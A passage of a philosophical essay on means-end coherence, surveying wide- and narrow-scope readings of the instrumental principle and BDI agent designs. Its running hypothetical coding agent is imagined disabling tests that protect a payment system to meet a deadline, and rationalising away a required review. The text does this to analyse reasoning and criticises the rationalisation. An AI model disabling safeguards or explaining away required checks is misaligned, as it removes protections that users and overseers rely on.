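If O means "ought", the narrow reading has an ugly consequence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* considers someone who intends to stay in power and believes that he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival. The narrow reading implies that he ought to intend to kill his rival, which is the same bootstrapping problem as in the example of the student who cheats. On the wide reading, he ought only to avoid the incoherent combination of having this intention and belief without intending to kill his rival, and he can do that by giving up his intention to stay in power.

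Beliefs raise the same difficulty. Believing that he is Superman, and that Superman can fly, does not give a man a good reason to believe that he can fly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Broome adds that every proposition entails itself, so if merely believing something made it reasonable to believe whatever it entails, every belief would make itself reasonable.

Thomas Hill proposed the wide reading in 1973 as an interpretation of Kant, and Patricia Greenspan developed a version in 1975. In *Impartial Reason* (1983), Stephen Darwall used the idea against a popular theory on which all of a person's reasons depend on her desires or ends. One argument for that theory is that a person who does not intend the means to her ends is irrational, so she must be failing to respond to her reasons, and those reasons must come from her ends. Darwall gives the example of Jo, who intends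 to kill Jay in the most violent way possible and believes that this requires using a cleaver, but does not intend to use one. If the argument worked, Jo would have a strong reason to use the cleaver. Darwall accepts that Jo is irrational but denies that Jo is ignoring a reason. Jo has broken a requirement of coherence, but this implies nothing about what there is reason to do.

Defenders of the narrow reading might weaken it to the claim that someone who intends an end has *a reason* to intend the means, which other reasons may outweigh. Way replies in *Defending the Wide-Scope Approach to Instrumental Reason* that this is too weak to explain why failing to intend the means is irrational. Suppose you intend to ride a rollercoaster and know that you must stand in line, but don't intend to stand in it. You are plainly irrational. But people often fail to intend things they have some reason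 to intend, and usually there is nothing wrong with that.

Defenders of the narrow reading can also read O as "rationality requires" instead of "ought". The tyrant would then be rationally required to intend the murder, but it wouldn't follow that he ought to. In *The Symmetry of Rational Requirements*, Way finds even this implausible when the end or the belief is itself irrational. Someone who drops a wishful means-end belief and never intends the means doesn't seem to have failed to do anything rationality required. This objection has some force, but it is much weaker than the original one. Defenders can answer that rationality did require the intention for as long as the person held the belief, and that the requirement lapsed when he dropped it. Niko Kolodny goes further and treats bootstrapping as evidence that people don't necessarily have a reason to comply with such requirements. The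 tyrant example therefore refutes the narrow reading only if we also assume that people ought to do what rationality requires.

### Was Kant on the wide side?

Hill reads Kant as telling everyone to "take the necessary means or else give up the end". This interpretation became standard, but Schroeder argues that it is a mistake. On this wide-scope reading, the instrumental principle applies to all agents whatever their ends, which makes it an unusual categorical imperative. But Kant thought that hypothetical imperatives were easy to account for, and that categorical imperatives were hard to account for because they do not depend on anyone's ends. Jean Hampton accepted that the two are equally mysterious and concluded that Kant was wrong. Schroeder thinks it more likely that Kant meant something else.

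Schroeder finds support for the narrow reading in Kant's *Groundwork*, which separates imperatives about ends that people actually have from "problematic" imperatives about ends that they might have. Kant later called the phrase "problematic imperative" contradictory, in an introduction to the *Critique of Judgment* that he left unpublished. The narrow reading makes sense of this objection, because someone who lacks the end is not yet under any imperative. On the wide reading, having the end makes no difference to what one is required to do, so it is hard to see why Kant would have drawn the distinction or worried about its name. Schroeder adds that Kant argues that hypothetical imperatives are analytic by examining the concept of willing an end, but that Kant would have had to examine the concept of an agent to establish the wide reading.

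Kant would then seem to face the problem of the tyrant, or of Schroeder's own example, in which an aspiring axe-murderer ought to sharpen his axe. Schroeder's answer relies on Kant's two words for the will. People can choose wicked ends with their *Willkür*, the general capacity for choice that animals also have, but they cannot will them with their *Wille*, the lawgiving faculty, because wicked ends fail the test of the categorical imperative. If hypothetical imperatives concern only ends willed in this stricter sense, no imperative requires the axe-murderer to sharpen his axe.

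Schroeder's textual case is strong, but his solution implies that an axe-murderer who neglects to sharpen his axe does not break the instrumental principle, although he is as incoherent as the swimmer. This solution also fits poorly with Kant's remark about the doctor and the poisoner. Anyone who wants to say that wicked people can be instrumentally irrational needs another answer to the tyrant case, and most have looked for it in the wide-scope reading.

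### Ends that cannot be given up

The wide reading spares the tyrant from having to intend murder because he has other ways to comply. Kieran Setiya, drawing on Greenspan's 1975 paper, asked in 2007 what happens when those other ways are closed. Mark Schroeder and Matthew Bedke raised similar objections. The argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, runs as follows:

1. The tyrant ought to give up his intention to stay in power, or give up his means-end belief, or intend to kill his rival. (This is the wide requirement, with O read as "ought".)
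2. He is unable to give up the intention, and he is unable to give up the belief.
3. So intending to kill his rival is a necessary means to doing what step 1 says he ought to do.
4. If one ought to do something, one ought to take any necessary means to it.
5. So he ought to intend to kill his rival.

The argument uses step 4, not factual detachment, to get from the disjunction to the conclusion about the murder. Step 4 looks like common sense. For example, if you ought to be in Leeds by noon and only the nine o'clock train will get you there, you ought to catch that train.

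Way's example of an unalterable intention is a smoker who is psychologically incapable of giving up his intention to smoke, and who would have to buy cigarettes to do so. By the same reasoning, he ought to intend to buy cigarettes, even if he ought not to be smoking at all. For readers who doubt that such a smoker is possible, Way imagines someone with the technology to restore the intention whenever the smoker is about to lose it. A software developer could do something similar to the coding agent. Suppose the program running the agent restores the Friday release as its end before every step, and the agent cannot give up the belief that it will meet the Friday deadline only if it intends to switch off the tests protecting the payment system. If the argument is sound, and if the agent really has intentions, it ought to intend to switch off the tests.

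One can resist the argument by rejecting step 4, and Broome suggested to Way a counterexample to that step. In it, you ought to see the doctor and must take the day off work to do so, but if you took the day off, you would watch television instead. So you ought not to take the day off, even though it is a necessary means to something you ought to do. Way replies that a more cautious rule, covering only means that are both necessary and sufficient, avoids the objection. The rule would not cover the day off, which is not sufficient for seeing the doctor. It would still cover the smoker who can't give up his intention, because intending to buy cigarettes is both necessary and sufficient for his coherence.

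Michael Bratman, a philosopher of action who regards intentions as parts of larger plans, argues against step 1. He holds that we have reason to be means-end coherent only because we have reason to govern our own lives. Someone who can no longer revise an end is not governing himself in that part of his life, so he has no reason there to be coherent, and therefore none that could become a reason to commit the murder. Bratman admits that such a person still violates a requirement of rationality if he is incoherent, so on this view people sometimes have no reason to be rational. Brunero raises a more serious problem, which is that a tyrant may not know he can't give up his end. He may think hard about whether to stay in power, decide that he should, and intend the murder as a result. He seems to be governing himself, so he should still have Bratman's reason for coherence, and with it a reason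 to commit the murder.

Way keeps step 1 and limits step 4, using a distinction between two kinds of reason for an attitude. In Gregory Kavka's puzzle, you will receive a million dollars for *intending* to drink an unpleasant toxin. Philosophers call the prize a state-given reason for the intention, because it is a benefit of having the intention, not of drinking the toxin. The fact that the toxin will make you ill is what they call an object-given reason against the intention, because it concerns what drinking the toxin would be like.

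Way argues that state-given reasons pass to necessary means, but object-given reasons do not. If having one attitude would benefit you, and you can have it only by having another, the second attitude is useful too. But suppose Harry has good reason to give money to charity, and so an object-given reason to intend to give it, but he cannot intend to give unless he also intends to tell all his colleagues. It doesn't follow that he has any reason to tell them. He could give the money first and then keep quiet, and telling them might only annoy them. So although intending to tell is a necessary means to intending to give, his object-given reason to intend to give does not give him an object-given reason to intend to tell.

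Way therefore needs an object-given reason to avoid means-end incoherence. He proposes that if you can ride the rollercoaster only by standing in line, that fact is itself the reason not to intend to ride without intending to stand in line. The reason is object-given because it concerns riding and standing in line, not any benefit of having coherent intentions. If Way is right, the reason behind the smoker's wide-scope requirement does not give the smoker a reason to intend to buy cigarettes.

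Way raises a difficulty for his own view. Object-given reasons for intentions normally come from reasons for the actions intended. Here the matching reason would be a reason not to ride without standing in line, and since nobody *can* ride without standing in line, many philosophers would deny that there could be a reason against it. Way responds with the example of a show that starts in an hour, a thousand miles away. You can't see it, so on the same assumption there is no reason not to see it. Yet the fact that you can't see it is a reason not to intend to, and that reason seems to be object-given. The example makes Way's view defensible, but it doesn't show that the necessity of a means works the same way. Harry's case is the more persuasive part of the reply, because it casts doubt on step 4 whatever the source of our reasons for coherence.

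Broome's reply is the shortest. In earlier work he wrote that people *ought* to intend the means they believe necessary to their ends. In 2005 he withdrew "ought" as careless, and he now claims only that rationality requires this. He leaves open whether anyone has reason to do what rationality requires. Without "ought" in step 1, the rule in step 4 has nothing to apply to, and there is no obvious parallel rule for coherence. Of the eight combinations of attitudes, the same seven are coherent whether or not the tyrant can reach them. We can say that his only options are incoherence and an intention to murder without adding that he ought to choose the murder. But Way objects that this leaves it puzzling why rational decisions should have anything to do with reasons, even when the agent knows all the relevant facts.

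### From either-or to each

Raz thinks the wide reading fails even for someone who is able to change his mind. Suppose you have a reason either to drop your end or to take the means. According to Raz, a reason is a reason to do whatever would conform to it. Taking the means would conform to this reason, and so would dropping the end, so you have a reason to do each, although no reason to do both. If Raz is right, the tyrant who has a reason to be coherent has a reason to intend to kill his rival after all.

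Everyday cases make the principle attractive. In *Instrumental Mythology*, Schroeder (2005) considers someone who ought to buy a gallon of milk from a shop that stocks two brands. It doesn't follow that she ought to buy brand A, because brand B would do. But she seems to have a reason to buy brand A and a reason to buy brand B. "Ought" and "reason" may therefore follow different rules, which defenders of the wide-scope reading had tended to overlook.

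Broome offers a counterexample to Raz's principle in which you have good reason to avoid being hungry this afternoon. You could do this by eating the tasty lunch in front of you or by killing yourself. The principle implies that you have a reason to kill yourself, but Broome thinks you plainly have none, not even a weak one.

Raz stands by the principle. He argues that powerful reasons against suicide don't show that there is no reason for it, since reasons for and against an action normally coexist. To test the intuition, he takes the powerful reasons away. Suppose your only reason to stay alive is to water a beautiful flower this evening, and the flower will die in two days whatever you do. Raz asks whether it is still so clear that avoiding hunger gives you no reason at all for suicide. He also limits the principle to reasons to bring about an either-or state of affairs, which excludes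 either-or statements that are true only because you have a reason for one of the two actions.

Raz has to insist on this because his principle would otherwise turn a reason to do one thing into a reason to do anything. Many systems of logic permit the step from "you have a reason to do A" to "you have a reason to do A or B", for any B. Raz's principle would then give you a reason to do B, so any reason to post a letter would yield a reason to burn down the post office. Raz rejects the first step as unintuitive and unjustified. His position is consistent, but it means his argument depends on a substantial claim about the logic of reasons.

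Simon Rippon's *In Defense of the Wide-Scope Instrumental Principle* rejects the principle behind Raz's argument, which Rippon calls Liberal Transmission: if you have a reason to do something, you have a reason to do it in each possible way, though not in more than one. He argues that this principle and its close relatives are false, so someone may have a reason to be coherent without having a reason either to take the means or to drop the end. Rippon wants to keep what he calls the rationality of cleverness, meaning whatever is rational about good means-end reasoning towards bad ends, without implying that bad ends create reasons.

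On Way's version of the wide reading, the fact that one thing is necessary for another gives everyone a reason against the incoherent combination. Way shows that if Raz's principle is also true, everyone has a reason to intend every necessary means to anything. For example, if nobody could kill the president without hiring an assassin, you would have a reason to intend to hire one, even if you wanted the president to live a long life.

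Schroeder thinks such conclusions may be true even though they sound false. When people mention a reason, they usually mean one worth taking into account, so "there is a reason for you to eat your car" sounds absurd. It sounds a little less absurd if the speaker explains that the car contains your recommended daily allowance of iron, and less still if he adds that this is about as weak as reasons get. Similarly, the tyrant might have a reason to intend the murder, but one far too weak to matter.

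Raz can hardly object to this defence, since he uses it to explain why nobody would ordinarily mention a reason to kill yourself to avoid hunger. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it serves his opponents equally well. Either we can accept a negligible reason for suicide, in which case we can also accept one for the tyrant's intention, or we should reject Raz's principle. The wide reading survives either way. This seems a fair answer, and it makes Raz's argument less threatening than the argument from unalterable ends, which concluded with an "ought" rather than just a reason.

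### Three exits of unequal merit

Both objections so far depend on a claim about what people ought to do or have reason to do. The symmetry objection applies to the wide-scope reading even if nobody has any reason to be coherent. On that reading, the agent complies equally well by intending the means, dropping the end or giving up the means-end belief, but these responses do not seem equally rational.

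Suppose the coding agent resolves its incoherence by dropping its belief that the release needs a review. If it has just read a new policy that exempts small releases, nothing is wrong. But it might drop the belief *because* it isn't going to request a review, like a man who concludes that his cough can't be serious because he doesn't intend to see a doctor. Both cases satisfy the wide-scope requirement. Dropping the end can also look more like evading the principle than obeying it.

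Schroeder presses the objection mainly by discussing a related failing, in which you believe you ought to do something but don't intend to do it. People who follow their conscience form the intention because of the belief, while people who rationalise abandon the belief because they aren't going to act on it. Schroeder complains that, on the wide reading, these are equally good ways to comply. Kolodny and Benjamin Kiesewetter make similar complaints, though the three don't all draw the same conclusion. Kiesewetter hopes to explain what is wrong with incoherence through people's reasons, without separate coherence requirements of either scope.

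Way accepts that some ways of resolving the incoherence are better than others, but denies that the wide-scope requirement has to explain why. Being rational involves having coherent attitudes and also holding and revising them on a suitable basis. Separate "basing principles" cover the second part. We need these principles anyway, because a belief that the evidence supports can still be held irrationally, for instance out of wishful thinking. Brunero and Broome defend the wide-scope reading in much the same way.

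Way sketches two forms such principles could take. On the first, a good basis preserves correctness, as a valid argument preserves truth. If it is correct to believe that you ought to do something, it is correct to intend to do it. But correctly predicting that you won't do it doesn't make it correct to stop believing that you ought to. On the second, a belief is a good basis for dropping an attitude only if the belief's truth would be a reason against that attitude. Either form would explain what is wrong with the coding agent's convenient change of mind. Even if it is true that the agent won't request a review, that has no bearing on whether the release needs one.

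Dropping the end is harder to classify. Way says that giving up an end because you aren't going to take the means is typically unreasonable, the mark of an irresolute person. Sometimes it surely is. But a swimmer who knows she won't register can infer that she won't race, and that looks like a good reason to stop intending to race. It would be worse to keep planning around a race she knows she will miss. So the intuition that taking the means is the only reasonable response is strong when the alternative is dropping the belief, but rather weak when the alternative is dropping the end, and it supports the narrow reading less as a result.

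Schroeder warned that appealing to extra principles would turn the wide reading into the narrow one. If a separate principle forbids you to change the belief, you can satisfy both principles only by forming the intention. This is the valid inference described earlier, from O(P) and O(P → Q) to O(Q). Way answers that basing principles forbid only changing the belief for a bad reason. The coding agent may not drop its belief on the ground that it won't request a review, but it may drop the belief after reading the new policy. It can therefore obey every principle without ever intending the review.

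Way also describes a version of the principle that lies between the two readings. It leaves the belief outside the requirement and keeps the end inside:

- If the agent believes the means is necessary, then O(if it intends the end, it intends the means).

On this version the coding agent can comply by intending the review or by giving up the release. If it gives up the belief, the requirement no longer applies to it. That matches the intuition that abandoning the belief isn't a way of obeying the principle, and the tyrant can still comply by giving up power. This version seems the best of the three for anyone troubled by the symmetry objection, though it still needs basing principles to separate an honest change of belief from a convenient one.

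### States and processes

An agent violates the wide requirement in only one of the eight combinations, where it has the end and the belief but not the intention to take the means, and it violates the narrow requirement in that same one. The readings differ only over agents who lack the end or the belief, since these agents satisfy the wide requirement but aren't under the narrow one. Kolodny concludes that if the principle governs which attitudes people have at a given moment, the choice of scope matters no more than the difference between satisfying a requirement and merely not violating it.

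Kolodny thinks the choice of scope matters because the important requirements govern processes rather than states. Fink asks whether rationality requires us to be in particular states or to undergo particular processes. A state requirement concerns which attitudes an agent has together, while a process requirement concerns how the agent forms, keeps and drops them. Kolodny holds that only process requirements can guide anyone's reasoning, because someone who discovers that she is incoherent needs to know what to do next. He also thinks that once we have listed all the process requirements, we will not need state requirements.

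The wide and narrow readings give different results when the requirement applies to processes. Suppose that at ten o'clock the coding agent has the end and the belief but not the intention to request a review. A narrow process requirement requires it to form that intention on the basis of the other two attitudes. A wide one requires it either to form the intention or to revise one of the others. If the agent gives up the release at noon, it satisfies the wide requirement but not the narrow one. The narrow version is plausible as a description of how means-end reasoning normally runs, because the agent can reason to the review from its end and its belief, but not from the mere absence of an intention. It is much less plausible as a complete account of what the agent may do, because the agent could have learned at eleven that the release is a bad idea.

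One way to make the wide formula cover processes is to add times to it, so that the agent is required not to have the end at ten, or not to have the belief at ten, or to intend the review at noon. But once ten o'clock has passed, the agent cannot change what it intended and believed then. If it had both the end and the belief, it can comply only by intending the review at noon. Broome observed that such a requirement therefore seems to become a requirement to form the intention, which the wide reading was meant to avoid. An agent that sensibly gave up the release at eleven, and so did not intend the review at noon, would violate it. Philosophers have proposed more careful formulas, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports continuing disagreement about whether any of them preserves all three ways of complying without reducing to a requirement about a single moment.

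Kiesewetter disputes Kolodny's claim that requirements on states cannot guide anyone. Evidence gives people reasons to be in a state, such as believing something, and it still guides their thinking. But wishful thinking is difficult to explain without process requirements. A man's wish and his belief may be unobjectionable separately, together, and even in the order they arose. His mistake was to base the belief on the wish. The same holds for a coding agent that stops believing a review is necessary because it doesn't intend to request one. Its attitudes are then coherent, and only a requirement about how it arrived at them can explain its mistake.

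## Planning agents in philosophy and software, 1987 to 1995

Intentions usually last for some time. If a swimmer decides on Monday to race on Saturday, much of what she does in between depends on that decision. Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) sets out a theory of intention based on this fact, treating intentions as parts of larger, unfinished plans. Within a few years, computer scientists used the theory to write programs with separate stores for beliefs, desires and intentions, which became known as BDI agents.

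### Why agents plan ahead

*Planning and the Stability of Intention*, by Bratman, gives two reasons why people don't put off every decision until the moment of action. They may not have enough time to deliberate then, and they need to coordinate with others and with their own later activities. If Bratman intends to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday, his spouse can plan to meet him, and he can arrange his weekend around the flight. A mere desire to be home on Sunday wouldn't support these arrangements, because it leaves open whether he will go.

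Because he intends to fly, he also has to work out how to get from the hotel to the airport, and his other intentions rule out some of the options. He can't take the afternoon limousine, because he intends to see an old friend that afternoon. He could take a cab or a bus afterwards, so he weighs speed against cost. Bratman calls plans means-end coherent if people fill them in as far as they believe is *now* required. This is the same "now" as in the standard formula, so the traveller can leave the choice between cab and bus until later.

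Intentions also have to fit together, given what the agent believes, whereas desires can conflict harmlessly. Bratman (1984) uses this difference in *Two Faces of Intention* to separate intending something from aiming at it. He imagines playing two difficult video games at once, one with each hand, and trying to hit a target in each. He knows the machines are linked so that he can't hit both, but trying for both improves his chances of hitting one. If trying to hit a target meant intending to hit it, he would be irrational, because he would have two intentions that he knew could not both succeed. Since his strategy is sensible, he must be aiming at the targets without intending to hit each of them. The example gives some independent support to the fine distinction that the standard formula needed for the man who might arrive on time by bicycle. It also implies that an agent can work skilfully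 towards an outcome it doesn't intend.

Plans would be of little use if people kept reconsidering them. Suppose Bratman has decided to go to the theatre instead of a concert, and finds that the tickets cost more than he expected. He might choose the concert if he reconsidered, but reconsidering takes time and could upset his other plans, and the concert may not be enough of an improvement to justify that. Bratman concludes that it can be reasonable to carry out an intention that one would reasonably have abandoned after reconsidering it.

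People rarely calculate whether reconsidering a plan is worthwhile. They rely on habits, which Bratman judges by how well they serve a person's rational desires in the long run. If a habit is reasonable, he considers it reasonable to follow it by not reconsidering on a particular occasion. This inference is open to question because a good habit can produce a bad result. Bratman limits it to avoid "rule-worship", which is following a useful rule for its own sake. He suggests that designers of artificial planners may not need the limit. That seems plausible, since a designer has to choose one policy for all occasions, whereas a person can always ask why she should stick to her policy today. Bratman later tried to answer that question by appealing to self-governance.

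### A design for a robot's reasoning

Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, turned the theory into a design for an artificial agent. They allow that an agent with unlimited computing power might work out at every instant which action has the highest expected utility, but real agents can't, because the world changes while they calculate. Their design uses the agent's existing plans to limit what it has to think about. A means-end reasoner proposes ways of completing unfinished plans, and another component proposes options when circumstances change. A filter removes options that conflict with existing plans, unless they meet preset conditions for overriding the filter, and the agent weighs the remaining options.

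The means-end reasoner may run at any time, but it *must* run when a plan is in danger of becoming means-end incoherent. The instrumental principle thus serves as a trigger for further reasoning. Bratman and his co-authors listed a way to detect this danger among the procedures that still had to be designed.

Bratman and colleagues illustrate the override with Rosie, a robot that sets out to replace the picture tube in a faulty display. She arrives to find that the contrast has been turned down, so she reconsiders her plan and turns it up, which saves an expensive tube. In another version, she finds that the old tube is repairable and correctly decides that repair is slightly better than replacement. But she would have done better to replace the tube at once and get on with her next job. Bratman and colleagues point out that making Rosie less likely to reconsider needlessly also makes her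 more likely to miss a worthwhile change, so no setting of the override will be right every time.

### When an agent may drop its goal

Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, define an agent's commitment by the conditions under which it can drop a goal. Their central notion is the persistent goal. According to a 1994 overview, *Cohen and Levesque*, an agent has a persistent goal that *p* if and only if

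- it has the goal that *p* will eventually be true, and believes that *p* is not true now, and
- it will not drop the goal until it believes either that *p* is true or that *p* never will be.

In Cohen and Levesque's account, an agent intends to do an action if it has a persistent goal of having done it after believing that it was about to do it. The belief requirement rules out doing the action by accident. They also describe a weaker, "relativized" commitment, which the agent may drop when it believes some further specified condition holds. For instance, a coding agent might drop its commitment to the Friday release if it believes the customer has canceled the order.

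Persistence alone doesn't make an agent take the means to its goal. The coding agent could keep the release as a persistent goal all week and never request a review, so long as it believed the release might still happen. Cohen and Levesque prove that persistent goals will eventually come about under certain conditions. But Creel (2005) reports in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* that Munindar Singh objected to their theorem because it makes the goals come about even if the agent never tries to achieve them.

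In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, Rao and Georgeff (1991) treat intention as a basic attitude alongside belief and goal, and describe three strategies for keeping or dropping an intention. For example, the coding agent might intend the Friday release and hear on Thursday either that the server will be down until Monday or that the customer no longer wants the release.

| Type of agent | Keeps the intention until | Server is down | Customer cancels |
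|---|---|---|---|
| Blindly committed | it believes it has succeeded | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| Single-minded | it believes it has succeeded, or stops believing that success is possible | Drops it | Keeps it |
| Open-minded | it believes it has succeeded, or no longer has the goal | Drops it | Drops it, if the news changes its goals |

Under Rao and Georgeff's axioms, an agent that intends something must also have it as a goal and believe it possible. A blindly committed agent can therefore keep an intention only by rejecting any change to its beliefs or desires that conflicts with it, which is how *BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) describes the agent.

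Under one of the 1991 axioms, an agent cannot put off an intention forever, so a blindly committed agent will eventually believe that it has succeeded. Rao and Georgeff acknowledge that this result holds whether or not the agent acts intentionally, which is close to Singh's complaint about Cohen and Levesque. They therefore prove a further theorem about single-minded agents that perform only intended actions and don't forget what they believed those actions would achieve.

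These rules limit which of the wide-scope reading's three ways out of incoherence an agent can use. A blindly committed coding agent can't drop the release, so it resembles the tyrant who is unable to give up power. It can still intend the review, or learn of a policy that makes the review unnecessary. The single-minded agent can also drop the release, but only once it stops believing that the release is possible. The open-minded agent can drop it whenever it loses the goal, and the axioms don't restrict why that happens. It could give up the release merely because it wasn't going to request the review. The rules control when an agent may drop an end, but they only partly serve the purpose of Way's basing principles.

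The two theories also disagree about a swimmer who knows she won't register and therefore stops intending to race. Cohen and Levesque allow this because she believes she will never race. Rao and Georgeff's single-minded agent has to keep the intention as long as racing remains an *option*, which it does until registration closes, whatever the swimmer expects to do. Their rule is better at preventing irresolute people from excusing themselves, but it also makes her keep intending to swim in a race she expects to miss.

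### Foreseen side effects

This disagreement comes from how the theories represent the future. Both use possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. An agent believes whatever is true in all the worlds it considers possible, and has as a goal whatever is true in all the worlds it has chosen. Cohen and Levesque treat each world as a single line of events, while Rao and Georgeff treat it as a tree whose branches are the courses of action open to the agent.

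Cohen and Levesque require the chosen worlds to be among those the agent considers possible. As a result, anything the agent thinks inevitable becomes one of its goals, including tomorrow's sunrise. A patient who wants a tooth filled, and believes that fillings always hurt, also has the goal of being in pain. Cohen and Levesque reply that the pain isn't a *persistent* goal, because she would drop it if she came to believe that the filling needn't hurt. Rao and Georgeff object that this helps only if she changes her mind. If she always believes that fillings hurt, Cohen and Levesque's theory still implies that she intends the pain.

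Rao and Georgeff's solution is to let the agent's chosen worlds include some that it doesn't consider possible. In one of these the patient has a painless filling, so not all her chosen worlds include pain, and she doesn't intend it. She can still use her belief about the pain when she plans, for example by packing a strong painkiller. The logic also implies that every agent intends every logical truth, which Rao and Georgeff accept as a common problem with possible worlds.

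The solution to the dentist problem also allows an agent to violate the instrumental principle. Suppose the patient believes that nobody ever gets a tooth filled without making an appointment. The logic lets her intend the filling without intending to make the appointment, just as it lets her intend the filling without intending the pain, because in both cases she believes only that one thing always goes with another. The standard formula separates the cases, because the appointment, unlike the pain, probably won't happen unless she intends it. None of the eight axioms in Rao and Georgeff's basic system draws this distinction, so a programmer who wants a means-end coherent agent has to build the coherence into its reasoning procedure.

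### One cycle of a BDI program

The 1995 design has three data structures, for beliefs, desires and intentions, together with a queue of events. In the practical version, programmers also write a library of plans. Each plan specifies the event that triggers it, the conditions under which the program can use it, and the steps to carry out. If a programmer built the coding agent this way, one cycle might run as follows:

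1. **Update beliefs.** The program reads that a customer wants a release by Friday, and records that the code is finished but nobody has reviewed it.
2. **Select a goal.** It lists the options that the new events make available, and adopts the Friday release.
3. **Choose a plan.** It finds a plan that the new goal triggers and whose conditions hold. The steps are to request a review, wait for approval and publish. It places this plan on a stack of plans in progress.
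4. **Act.** It carries out the next step, which is to request the review.
5. **Reconsider.** It checks for news and removes any goals and intentions that it has achieved or now believes impossible.

Rao and Georgeff put the steps in a slightly different order. The program collects information about outside events after it acts and uses it in the next cycle.

"BDI Agents: From Theory to Practice" describes a much larger system of this kind, OASIS, which was then on trial at Sydney airport with live radar data. It ran up to seventy or eighty agents at once, including one for each arriving aircraft. Another agent worked out the best landing order and committed to it single-mindedly, until it believed that all the aircraft had landed or no longer believed that the next one could arrive at its assigned time. Classical decision theory would require a new calculation whenever the wind changed, but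 the agent followed Bratman's argument for stable intentions and ignored such changes if the aircraft could still meet their times.

### Finding the missing step

If the BDI version of the coding agent fails to request a review, its programmer can look for the fault. If the release isn't among the program's adopted goals, the program lacks the end. If the library contains no plan in which a release needs a review, it lacks the means-end belief. If both are present, the program has had time to act, and the request is neither on the stack nor already sent, the program is means-end incoherent. The programmer should also check for other plans, because a stored plan records one way to reach a goal, and another may not need a review.

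A data structure labelled "intention" isn't necessarily an intention. Creel cites the computer scientist John McCarthy, who thought it legitimate to ascribe beliefs or intentions to a machine when this conveys the same information about the machine as it would about a person. The stack plausibly meets this standard, since it guides the program's actions and persists from one cycle to the next. An agent can also have intentions without a labelled structure. Rao and Georgeff note that a system specified in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions need not store them separately. They chose separate structures partly because these make a system easier to build and check, but their practical version still represents intentions only implicitly, through the stack.

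A language model is a network of numbers that training has adjusted, and its developers don't write an entry for its ends. They can assign it a goal by putting "ship the release by Friday" in its instructions, but that doesn't show that the model has adopted the goal. If the model then fails to request a review, nobody can look up whether it lacked the end, lacked the means-end belief, or had both and was incoherent. Observers have to infer its ends, usually from what it does. But if they count something as the model's end only when the model takes the necessary steps towards it, they will never find the model means-end incoherent, just as the swimmer's friends could never find her incoherent.

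## Whether anyone ought to be means-end coherent, 2005 to today

Suppose the programmer finds that the BDI version of the coding agent is means-end incoherent. The agent has broken some requirement, but it doesn't follow that the agent ought to do anything about it. Similarly, a father who lets his toddler move a bishop like a rook is breaking the rules of chess, but he may have no reason to stop.

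In 2005 Kolodny and Raz, in separate articles, questioned whether there is any reason to be coherent. Kolodny asked, "Why be rational?" The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this question makes sense only for structural rationality, which is coherence among one's attitudes. If being substantively rational means doing what one has most reason to do, then asking for a reason to be substantively rational is asking for a reason to do what one has reason to do.

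### A reason for every occasion

Anyone who fits the standard formula violates the requirement, whatever her end and however trivial the lapse, so a reason to comply would have to exist on every such occasion. The most obvious candidate is that people who usually take the means to their ends get more of what they want. That may well give the swimmer a reason to be that kind of person, but a reason to have a disposition isn't a reason to act on it every time. A driver has good reason to make a habit of checking her mirrors, but no reason to check them when she is alone on a disused airfield. Similarly, a man might have a reason to be generally coherent but no reason to be coherent about a murder he is planning.

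Kolodny doubts that we have a reason even for the disposition to be coherent. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, people can become coherent by giving up a sensible end as easily as by giving up a foolish one, so a tendency towards coherence may not make them more likely to do what they have reason to do. This seems too pessimistic about people whose ends are mostly worthwhile, since they presumably gain by pursuing them, but it is a good reason not to assume that coherence is beneficial.

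Even if people always had a reason to be means-end coherent, that reason might be too weak. Other considerations can outweigh a reason, and someone who acts against an outweighed reason has usually done nothing wrong. Broome therefore objected that a reason to be coherent doesn't explain why incoherent people always seem to have gone wrong. To explain that, we would need to show that they *ought* to be coherent.

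It is also hard to say what kind of reason this could be. It would have to bear on beliefs and intentions together, but a reason for a belief shows that the belief is likely to be true, while a reason for an intention shows that the action is worth doing. People also rarely consider their own coherence when they make up their minds. A coding agent unsure whether a release needs a review should look up the policy, and it would be odd for it to ask which answer best fits its intentions. Kolodny holds that the coherence a belief would bring is the wrong kind of reason to hold it, much as the million-dollar prize in Kavka's puzzle seems the wrong kind of reason to intend to drink the toxin.

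Nicholas Southwood and others reply that it is a mistake to demand a further reason to be coherent. They compare this demand with the question of why one should be moral, which H. A. Prichard argued in 1912 has no answer outside morality and needs none. Kolodny finds it fetishistic to pursue coherence for its own sake, and Brunero doubts that the authority of coherence is self-evident, as Prichard thought moral duties were. Brunero's doubt seems right at least for wicked ends. If a would-be murderer never gets round to buying the poison, it is far from obvious that he had any reason to avoid this incoherence.

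### Raz on malfunction

Raz agrees that the woman who has decided to buy a car but will never make an offer has gone wrong, but he denies that her mistake is ignoring a reason. Following a suggestion in Bratman's 1987 book, he locates the fault in the processes and habits that lead from ends to intentions. Her failure reveals what he calls an "executive defect", a limit on her ability to be an effective agent. The would-be murderer who never buys the poison has the same defect. The result is better than if he had functioned well, but that is luck, and he deserves no credit.

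On this view the capacity to act effectively is valuable much as eyesight is. We value eyesight for what we can do with it, but it doesn't follow that every use of it is valuable. Raz can therefore accept the point about dispositions without finding a reason for each occasion.

Raz rejects the objection that someone left with a faulty set of attitudes by a faulty process has a reason to repair the set. He draws a comparison with contradictory beliefs. A person who discovers a contradiction among her beliefs learns that at least one of them is false, but she already knew that some of her beliefs must be false. She can't tell from the contradiction which one to drop, and if she suspends them all she may lose more truths than errors. Philosophers who study the paradox of the heap are in this position. They believe that taking one grain from a heap always leaves a heap, and that a single grain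 is not a heap, and most don't give up either belief just because the two lead to a contradiction. Raz concludes that a contradiction as such is no reason to change one's beliefs, and that the same goes for conflicts involving intentions.

The comparison is less convincing for intentions. People keep both beliefs about the heap because each is well supported and nobody can find the error. The swimmer has no error to look for and can end the conflict by deciding whether to race. Unless that decision is difficult, it is hard to see why she should put it off.

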